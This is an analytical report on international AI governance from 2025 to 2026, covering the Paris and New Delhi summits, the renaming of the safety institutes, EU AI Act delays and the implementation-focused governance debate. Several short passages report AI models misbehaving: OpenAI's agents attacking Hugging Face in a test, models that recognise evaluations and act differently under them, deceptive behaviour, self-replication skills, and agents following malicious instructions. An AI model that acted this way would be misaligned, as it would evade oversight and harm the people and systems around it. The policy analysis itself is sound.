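In March 2025 OpenAI published a fuller account of its thinking on safety. It said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single sudden leap, so it had treated early models with great caution, releasing its GPT-2 text generator in stages in 2019. It now expected a continuous series of improving systems, in which it would learn from each one how to make the next safer. It said it might still keep riskier models in controlled settings. Altman's 2023 essay had similarly said that OpenAI would change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

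That leaves the company to judge when the balance has shifted, so its checks before a release matter greatly. Murati gave evidence about those checks in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought over its change from a non-profit into a for-profit company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes her sworn testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. Asked if he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". This is one witness's account, though a witness under oath risks more than an anonymous source does. Musk lost the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the jury was deciding a different question, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Murati was right.

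After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training because of what its models had done before release. Outsiders had trouble learning from the same events. On 2 September, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published a letter that called the company's account of them "insufficient". The congressman had asked for the logs, and OpenAI had not released them.

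## February 2025: the Paris summit turns to investment and adoption

The ministers who met in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair. Most of the programme was about putting AI to use, sharing its benefits and attracting investment, and frontier safety became one subject among many.

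### How France changed the meeting

France called the event the AI Action Summit. In the Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, President Emmanuel Macron wrote that it was "time to act", and his special envoy, Anne Bouverot, wanted to move the subject "from science fiction to reality". The organisers invited almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society, whereas about 150 people had attended Bletchley. They also added a science conference, a cultural weekend and a business day at a start-up campus.

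France justified the wider invitation on the grounds that only seven countries took part in all the major international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. Delegates at Bletchley had made a similar complaint. France also asked attending countries to present their own measures for rolling out AI quickly, which no earlier host had put on the agenda.

More than 700 people prepared the summit in five working groups.

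| Track | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Innovation and culture | Faster adoption, infrastructure, copyright, reliable news |
| Future of work | Effects on jobs, training, talks between employers and workers |
| Trusted AI | Safety, cybersecurity, malicious use, disinformation, discrimination |
| Public interest AI | Shared data and open models, concentration of the market |
| Global governance of AI | Coordinating existing initiatives, including absent countries |

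Only the "Trusted AI" group worked mainly on safety, and it also had to cover disinformation and discrimination. Its members included more than 20 states and about 30 companies. The organisers described safety as central to trust and planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would rehearse responses to cyberattacks. However, they planned only to "take stock" of the Seoul commitments rather than agree on thresholds.

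### How much of the money was new, or public

Macron closed the first day by announcing €109 billion of investment in France. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Macron (2025) said the money was private and came from French and foreign investors, and told them that choosing France and Europe for AI was "exactly what this summit is about". He said the summit had "confirmed" the investments.

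Two pledges made up nearly two thirds of the total. Stargardter, who listed the main pledges for the news agency Reuters, reported €20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield and a sum from the United Arab Emirates that "could hit" €50 billion. According to Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025), France had announced the Emirati deal on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Amazon's contribution dated from May 2024. Fluidstack, a cloud company, had signed only a memorandum of understanding for its €10 billion.

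Some of the projects have since moved forward. The French Economy Ministry's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026) counted 13 investors that had announced data centres at the summit or at later investment events, and more than three quarters of them had secured a site or were about to. By June 2026, 11 had a site, according to Choose France (2026), the government's brochure for its annual investment conference. The brochure gives two totals for the electricity that investors had secured, 6 and 15 gigawatts, and the ministry's January figure of 5.8 supports the lower one. Securing sites and grid connections is progress, but it doesn't show how much of the €109 billion investors have spent. Adding up the announcements also counts some money twice, because the €30 billion Brookfield announced in 2026 included its €20 billion from Paris, according to ActuIA.

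Public money was a small part of the French effort. A French Senate report put the cost of the whole national AI strategy, which began in 2018, at €2.4 billion.

On the second day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that investors had "earmarked" €150 billion of this for Europe over five years, and that EU funds would top it up. Of the remaining €50 billion, €20 billion was for four "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission said in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (European Commission, 2025) that its initial share would come from existing EU programmes.

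So the new public money was modest, and none of it came from a safety budget. The better argument for crowding out is that investors wanted simpler AI rules in return. Open Future, a European digital-policy group, notes in *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race* (2026) that the private pledge was explicitly conditional on such rules, and asks whether the €150 billion was coming anyway. If it was, Europe was offering lighter regulation for money it would have received regardless. This doesn't prove that the pledge changed any law, since Macron was already promising to simplify regulation.

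### What the statement kept and dropped

The summit's final text is the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). One short paragraph, the fifth of six, covers safety. In it, the signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", and they also promised to continue working on transparency. Elsewhere in the statement, "safe" is one of seven adjectives describing the AI they wanted.

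The Paris signatories left out the specific dangers that ministers had named in Seoul, as well as the plans for thresholds and for cooperation between safety institutes. The word "frontier" doesn't appear in their text. They also didn't mention Bengio's first full scientific report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley and which came out 12 days before the summit.

The signatories replaced safety with other subjects. For the first time at a summit, governments discussed AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency agreed to track. They backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform to fund public-interest AI, such as open data sets and tools that no company would find profitable. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue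 on AI Governance. Several of these measures are forms of governance, so the text is much weaker on safety than on governance.

The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, before the leaders arrived in Paris. American pressure could have affected earlier drafts, but what the American delegation said and did at the summit came too late to change the text.

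### Who signed, and why two countries refused

Counts of the signatories differ. The Élysée's first release lists 57 countries, with Estonia entered twice. A corrected list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, an organiser of sustainability events, counted 61 countries. Seven of the countries on the Canadian list are African, up from three at Bletchley. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had not signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, signed in Paris. The first release also names organisations such as UNESCO and Hugging Face, but no developer of frontier models.

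The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's declaration. Their absence mattered more for safety than the number of signatories suggests, because most frontier developers are American and the British government had started the summit series.

Britain refused to sign the declaration because it considered the text too weak. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with the harder questions about national security (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, gave almost the same explanation and added that Britain had signed the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

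Not everyone believed the government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to find what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal to sign, citing the industry's need for energy and the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington. Britain could have signed and published its objections, as governments often do, so a wish to stay close to the new US administration probably played some part. That is an inference, though, and the government's later emphasis on security fits its explanation.

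The American government gave no official reason at the time. The Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* cited reports that the United States disliked words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". If so, the Law Gazette was right to suggest that the two countries refused to sign for opposite reasons, with Britain wanting more on security and the United States objecting to the social and environmental aims.

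### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance addressed the leaders on the second day. According to the Spectator's transcript, he said he had not come to talk about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about "AI opportunity". He added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the four priorities he set out:

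- keep American AI the world standard
- avoid excessive regulation
- remove ideological bias from AI
- make AI's growth good for workers

The Daily Signal (2025) quoted a qualification by Vance that many reports omitted. He said his emphasis on AI opportunity did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He mainly criticized European regulation, which he thought could kill a young industry.

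Supporters saw an overdue reset. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Nextgov (*Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025) that earlier summits had been "pessimistic and foreboding". Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". Other analysts told Nextgov that safety protocols and consumer protection would help.

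The administration had acted on its priorities before the speech, which alone would be weak evidence of them. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

### A missed chance or a correction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity in a statement on its final day. He expected AI systems to match a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. On that timetable, putting off the hard questions for a year used up much of the time available to answer them. Amodei wanted governments to ensure that companies' safety policies were transparent and robust, and to track the economic effects of AI. Bengio also said that the summit had missed its chance, arguing that leaders should take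 major risks far more seriously given how soon the science suggested they could arrive.

One can accept their argument and still think jobs and energy are important. In Seoul, governments had set themselves a task that was due at the Paris summit. Several companies had also missed the deadline for their safety frameworks, and the summit would have been a good place for heads of government to ask them why.

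The French organisers answered that safety was a condition for people to trust AI, but only one of the things that would determine whether AI served the public. They worried that a few companies would control the technology, and that countries without influence over those companies would have to accept the results. A summit limited to frontier risk leaves those countries out, as Bletchley largely did. Workers facing changes to their jobs in 2025 also had a claim on leaders' time, and a statement backed by 58 countries has a legitimacy that an agreement among ten rich ones lacks.

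Vance's supporters defended the same turn away from safety for reasons the French organisers would reject. France wanted governance to cover more subjects and include more countries, whereas Vance wanted less regulation. Treating the Paris summit as a single move from safety to deployment is therefore misleading.

I find France's case convincing on participation but much less so on thresholds. The Bletchley organisers had justified a narrow agenda by pointing to other forums that dealt with present harms, but France could not make the same argument about frontier risk. The main alternative was the network of national safety institutes, which had first met only in November 2024, and two governments were about to change their institutes.

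### New names for the institutes

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. But the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the organisers at Bletchley had promised it would study bias. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

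The institute's later publications mostly support Kyle, except on bias. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. That December it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on tests of more than 30 models. On two tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself without permission, success rates had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute's researchers also helped run a study of almost 77,000 people on political persuasion by chatbots. The institute's work on extreme risks didn't shrink, and "security" is a poor description of much of it.

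The United States went further in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would still test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, through voluntary agreements with companies. It would also assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments.

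Testing continued under the new name. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The biggest change was in what the public could read. In late 2024 the old institute and its British counterpart had published detailed tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI's best-known evaluation of 2025 covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is useful safety information, but it also serves a government that wants customers to buy American, and it gives outsiders no new information about the risks of the most capable American models.

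On the second day of the summit, the European Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's lawmakers. The 2022 proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. A revised product liability law already covers software that injures people or damages property, but it gives much less help to someone whom an AI system unfairly turns down for a job. The AI Act stayed in place, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

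## 2025 to 2026: the argument that governance happens in implementation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute two months after the Paris summit, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the benefits and risks of AI both arise mainly when people put it to use, so people should control it mainly at that stage. Their argument gave a reason to doubt the assumption of the summit's critics that governments lost time for governance when they spent it on adoption.

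The strongest version of the argument starts from the claim that a principle does little by itself. Nearly every government and large company has endorsed fairness and human oversight, but the word "fairness" doesn't tell a loan officer what to do. Someone at the bank has to decide which applicants an AI system may assess, which data it may read, how often it may be wrong before the bank switches it off, and who answers to a customer it wrongly turned down. These decisions bind people because nobody can use the system until a manager approves it. They also depend on facts the developer doesn't have, such as who the bank's customers are. If this is right, a government does more for governance by helping banks and hospitals buy AI competently than by spending the same time improving the wording of a declaration.

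### Why control the use rather than the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is a phishing attack. The attacker searches social media for a company's staff, has a model write each of them a persuasive email, and logs in with the passwords they give away. The model can't distinguish fraud from marketing, because the plan exists only in the attacker's software. Training models to refuse such requests deters casual attackers, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider it too brittle to be the main defence. They would rely more on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the email.

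They also think that accidents are hard for developers to foresee. Epic's sepsis model, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases when it was validated externally in hospitals, took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This predicted sepsis very well in the records of past patients, because doctors had prescribed the drugs to treat it. On a ward, the warning is useful only before the doctor suspects sepsis, when there is no prescription for the model to use.

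For policy, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, with an exception for transparency rules on developers. They would place control as low as possible in the chain that runs from governments through model developers and application developers to the organisations and people using a system. Many of the controls they recommend come from older branches of engineering:

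- audits before launch and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a preset limit
- "least privilege", the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires

They are sceptical of having a person approve every decision, which either cancels the time saved or turns the person into a rubber stamp.

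*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, warned that governments that fail to invest in such defences will be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as limiting who may have powerful AI. Those limits depend on a single chokepoint, whereas a system of many separate defences can still work if one fails.

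### Guidance from India and Singapore

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology announced its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to SCC Online's *India AI Governance*. The drafting committee based them on seven principles, or "sutras", written for banks, which it took from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, as the law firm JSA notes in *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025).

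The government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes India's approach as "deployment-first". The third sutra, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. The committee thinks existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of the risks. It recommends that anyone developing or deploying AI follow those laws, set up a way for people to report harm, and publish reports on the risks to people in India. It also recommends that regulators avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they consider them necessary. But it favours compulsory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors, to guard against loss of control.

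Singapore's guidance is narrower and more practical. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. An agent can send a payment or delete a file, so its mistakes may take effect before anyone reviews them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and enable users to act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but companies remain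 legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents bought from someone else.

### Two management standards

Organisations that want a method often start from one of two older documents. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions. *Map* means establishing what a system is for and whom it could harm, *measure* means testing for those harms, and *manage* means acting on the results. *Govern* covers the roles and policies that support the other three. NIST deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

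ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how organisations manage AI. An organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems its audits find. Outside auditors can certify compliance, which NIST's framework doesn't provide for. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not each system it uses, so a certified bank can still buy a flawed loan tool.

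### A loan assistant from purchase to retirement

Suppose a bank buys an AI assistant that reads loan applications, asks for missing documents, fetches credit records, and recommends whether a loan officer should approve them. A software supplier built it on another company's frontier model. The bank can control the system at eight steps.

| Step | Control | Who holds it | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
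| Procurement | Conditions in the contract, and the choice not to buy | Purchasing and risk departments | Contract, supplier's test results, risk assessment |
| Local testing | Minimum scores on the bank's own past loans | A team that doesn't report to the buyer | Test report with a pass or fail |
| Access rights | Limits on what the assistant can read and do | IT security | List of permissions, log of every action |
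| Training and launch | Officers who understand the tool and may overrule it | Head of lending | Training records, signed approval |
| Monitoring | Trigger levels and a stop switch | One named manager | Monthly figures, overrides, incident reports |
| Updates | No new version without a new test | The same manager and the testing team | Version history, new test report |
| Complaints | Review of a refusal by a person | Complaints department | Case file with the reasons |
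| Retirement | Removal of access, archiving of records | The named manager | Closing date, preserved logs, proof of data deletion |

The bank has the most power over the supplier before it signs. It can insist on test results, notice before the underlying model changes, access to logs, and help when something goes wrong. If it leaves these out of the contract, it has to rely on the supplier's goodwill later.

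Local testing makes a principle such as fairness measurable. Suppose the bank has records of 2,000 past loans, of which 200 defaulted, and the supplier advertises that the assistant catches 80% of defaults. On the bank's records it catches 110, or 55%. It also wrongly flags 180 of the 1,800 borrowers who repaid, or 10%. Among those who repaid, it flags 72 of the 450 borrowers under 30 (16%) and 108 of the 1,350 older ones (8%). The bank now has to decide whether it is acceptable to wrongly flag younger borrowers at twice the rate of older ones, and someone has to take responsibility for that decision.

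Even this test can't show how well the assistant judges the kind of people the bank used to refuse, because the bank knows how a loan turned out only if it granted the loan. The testers also need to check for the sepsis model's error. If the supplier trained the assistant on a field such as "passed to debt collectors", which staff fill in only after a borrower stops paying, the assistant will do very well on old records and fail on new applicants.

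Restricting the assistant's access limits the damage from mistakes that testing misses. The assistant needs to read an application and fetch a credit record, but it doesn't need to send a refusal letter or move money. An officer's approval can be a weak safeguard, because someone who handles 120 applications in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each and will probably start accepting the recommendations by default. The bank could instead send officers only the uncertain cases, and have them decide a random sample without seeing the recommendation, to measure how often they disagree with it.

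The stop switch is harder to build than to require. Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* reports that speakers at an event during the New Delhi summit week said a stop has to work across the whole workflow when an application combines several models or outside tools. If the bank halts only the model, another program might keep sending letters based on the model's last recommendations.

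The records in the last column are the best reason to take the implementation view seriously. When a bank postpones a launch because of a test report, the delay costs it money, which makes the report credible evidence that testing affects decisions. Banks also make far more such decisions than frontier developers do. But most of this evidence stays inside the bank unless a regulator or a court asks for it.

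### Adopters can't repair the model

The bank can find out that the assistant treats young applicants badly, but it can't see why, and it can't retrain a model that another company runs. The supplier may not be able to do these things either. Their options are to add a correction on top of the model, find a different model or stop using the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan puts much of the responsibility for control on the organisations with the least technical access.

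A large bank with several suppliers competing for its business can demand what it needs, but a small lender or a rural hospital usually gets the standard contract. Training can help public bodies ask for more, and India's committee recommends it for officials who buy AI.

The other reply is to attach legal duties to the system at every point in the supply chain. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. The supplier of a component and the company that builds the finished system must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the builder needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary one to a high-risk use, takes on the maker's duties, and the original maker must cooperate with it. The Act separately requires developers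 of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for breaching the supplier duties.

The same law illustrates why duties at the point of use aren't enough. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such images, while companies break it if they sell a system that is intended to make them, or that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A ban on users alone would have left the apps on sale and the police pursuing people one at a time. Lawmakers evidently didn't think they could handle this misuse mainly by regulating users.

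Documentation also has a limit, because a developer can only pass on what it knows. Bengio and colleagues found that some models recognise a test and behave differently in it, so these models may have faults that nobody in the chain has recorded.

### Some dangers come before the first customer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that involved no customer, so no purchasing manager or sector regulator could have prevented the attack. Nor could they prevent training from giving a model a harmful tendency that its developer doesn't notice.

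Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a laboratory also uses AI, and that its staff should apply least privilege, monitoring and circuit breakers to their own experiments, which is sensible advice. But they would then keep their list of controls while giving up much of their claim about where regulators should look, because the developer holds every control in this case, and a rule requiring a laboratory to contain its tests would regulate development.

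*AI as Normal Technology* makes a second argument about the most extreme dangers, which it calls speculative. It argues that a system has to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a dangerous system would fail early and its owners would redesign it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group rejects six of the earlier paper's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it adequately without alignment.

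Much of this disagreement is about whether good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. For the loan assistant it probably does. But if a model can tell when people are watching and has reasons to behave well only then, its clean record at the bank is weak evidence of what it would do with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect, partly with the help of AI.

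The argument also depends on how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns already slow adoption where mistakes could do serious harm. They and their colleagues examined about 50 uses of prediction software, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a study from August 2024, now two years old, in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The hospital survey in the first section is evidence against their view, because many hospitals adopted predictive models without the local checks that were supposed to slow adoption.

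### Implementation can mean a voluntary checklist

The Indian, Singaporean and NIST documents are all voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 binds only organisations that choose it or whose customers insist on it. The Indian government's Press Information Bureau writes that "current voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability", and that it isn't clear enough how to divide liability between developers, deployers and users. This is a serious gap, because the main attraction of governing through implementation is that someone answers for failure. The economist Ravindran, in Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans*, expects the real test to be enforcement in particular sectors, such as credit scoring.

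A voluntary standard can gain force when someone with power starts to rely on it. A bank supervisor can ask to see the test report, a large customer can refuse suppliers without a certificate, and a court can ask whether a company took the precautions its industry recommends. For example, in 2011 US regulators issued guidance on the models banks use. It called for independent experts to challenge each model and told banks to apply the same discipline to models they buy. Supervisors could raise the guidance at every inspection, so banks set up whole departments to follow it.

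Narayanan and Kapoor also trust the market to punish carelessness, and cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They admit that this didn't happen in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. Lending is closer to social media, because wrong refusals are harder to see than car crashes. A refused applicant rarely knows that the software was wrong, and the bank doesn't find out either, because it never sees the repayments it would have received. Market pressure is weakest in cases like this, so someone has to require the tests.

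Some organisations want to do the tests but lack the means. The Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing and auditing tools, is meant to help them. By February 2026, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it. According to CPPR, its founding framework attributes the gap between principles and practice to scarce resources and expertise. CPPR thinks shared tests would be a real gain for a government like Nigeria's or Tanzania's, but warns that the commons mandates no compliance and creates no liability, so it helps only organisations that are already willing to test.

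### What the EU postponed

The EU went further than India or Singapore by making implementation a legal duty. Under the AI Act, a bank that uses AI to judge someone's creditworthiness must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a serious risk, the bank must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and cover much of the loan assistant's table.

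The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before that date, and moved it to 2 December 2027. Besides credit, the delay covers AI in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. For AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the Omnibus moved the start by a year to 2 August 2028. The two main reasons lawmakers gave were delays in the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would check on them.

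Supporters of the implementation argument can defend the delay on those grounds. Without standards, banks would have written long files that no inspector could judge, and the duties would have become the checklists that critics complain about. The postponement may therefore be necessary to do the job properly. It also shows that governance at the point of use depends on people in distant standards committees and new public offices, and that governments had not got them ready in time.

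But banks keep buying software while they wait, and each purchase made in the meantime may escape the rules permanently. The Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union has now clarified that a supplier that has sold even one copy by then may keep selling the unchanged system without meeting the new requirements. If one supplier sells its first loan assistant in November 2027 and a rival sells an identical one in January 2028, only the rival has to meet the new requirements. Banks that buy from the first supplier in 2029 appear to be exempt too, because the exemption covers "operators", which in the Act include organisations using a system.

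The original Act already had this exemption, and the Omnibus extended it to cover another 16 months of sales. Many AI products will lose the exemption because they change often, but suppliers now have a reason to avoid improvements that count as significant. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The delay also left the EU with the opposite of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025 and the Omnibus didn't postpone them, but the AI-specific rules for a bank that uses such a model to refuse a loan are suspended until December 2027.

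The bank still has legal duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still stands. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A refused applicant can therefore still ask for a person to review the decision. The main loss is evidence, because until the new duties begin the AI Act doesn't require the bank to keep the logs and assessments that the reviewer or an inspector would want to read.

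Other changes in the Omnibus are permanent. Some weaken safeguards, and others make them easier to apply. Since February 2025, organisations had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. They now have to "support the development" of that understanding, with no specific level to reach, although staff training is one of the cheapest controls an adopter has. The Omnibus also lets organisations that use AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to companies that provide high-risk systems. A bank can now run a bias check that it might have avoided for legal reasons, though the text explicitly leaves this optional.

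The delay could reflect crowding out, since the investors behind the €150 billion pledge in Paris had asked for simpler rules, but late standards would have been a problem even without their request. Whatever the cause, the Omnibus poses a problem for the argument that governance happens in implementation. If governance happens at the point of use, the EU has postponed it for 16 months in the uses it had classed as high-risk. Banks should be able to produce the test reports and logs in 2027, before they can be fined for lacking them, if good practice would have emerged without the law.

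## February 2026: the New Delhi summit makes the use of AI its subject

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It had adopted a "deployment-first" approach to AI at home three months earlier, and it brought that approach to the summit. This was the first of the summits held in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and its organisers asked how AI could reach farmers, patients and schoolchildren in countries that build few AI systems themselves. Frontier safety, which had been nearly the whole agenda at Bletchley, was part of the work of one of the summit's seven groups.

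### What the host wanted

India organized the programme around three themes, called sutras (People, Planet and Progress), and seven working groups, called chakras. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, lists the groups' subjects as human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, democratizing AI resources and social good.

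Brazil and Japan co-chaired the group on Safe and Trusted AI. According to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), published the week before the summit, the group planned to deliver a library of testing tools, which became the Trusted AI Commons, and a "global governance framework for AI". The final declaration includes the commons but not the framework.

Abhishek Singh, who ran the government's IndiaAI Mission and helped organise the summit, told Transformer it had three aims: to have countries discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, to present India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and to give developing countries better access to compute, data and algorithms. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that in December the minister Jitin Prasada had said people should judge the summit by the lives it improved rather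 than the number of declarations it produced, which is a good standard but takes years to apply.

India also opened the summit to the public. Singh and colleagues put attendance at about 600,000, while *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by summit participants from the American think tank Brookings, gives 300,000 and calls the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in the country within two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Fortune). Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, had pledged $110 billion and $100 billion, but Reliance's pledge covers seven years and Adani's runs to 2035. If both spend at an even rate, they will have invested only about $50 billion after two years. Vaishnaw's total therefore either depends on large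 investments from others or includes money that will arrive much later.

### Seven pillars and the word "voluntary"

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is about 900 words long, excluding its list of endorsers. It has a section for each working group. Most sections state a goal and then acknowledge something the group produced.

| Pillar | What the signatories acknowledged | Status given in the text |
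|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | Voluntary |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note | Voluntary; the commons is also non-binding |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Voluntary |
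| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and practices | Voluntary |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling, and a playbook on the AI workforce | Principles voluntary |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI, and a playbook on infrastructure | Principles voluntary; playbook a "reference resource" |

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The signatories merely "take note" of most of these products, which is how diplomats acknowledge a document without approving it. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself, according to Singh and colleagues.

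The pillar on efficiency shows how little a voluntary principle may change. The signatories stressed the importance of energy-efficient AI while companies were announcing enormous data centres in India. Singh and colleagues point out that India's environmental assessment rules don't explicitly cover data centres, and that the government's 2023 guidelines on their energy use carry no penalties. The researchers want the government to set conditions on the centres' water and electricity use now, because adding them after construction will be much harder.

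The security pillar takes up about 100 of the declaration's 900 words. The signatories call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust and of the benefits of AI. They consider it important to understand "potential security aspects" better, and they support voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They name no specific danger and don't mention thresholds or testing before release. Bengio presented his second scientific report in New Delhi, but the declaration doesn't mention it or the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

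Safety got a similar amount of space in the Paris statement, but there governments at least acknowledged the earlier summits and the companies' commitments.

### Counting words in four declarations

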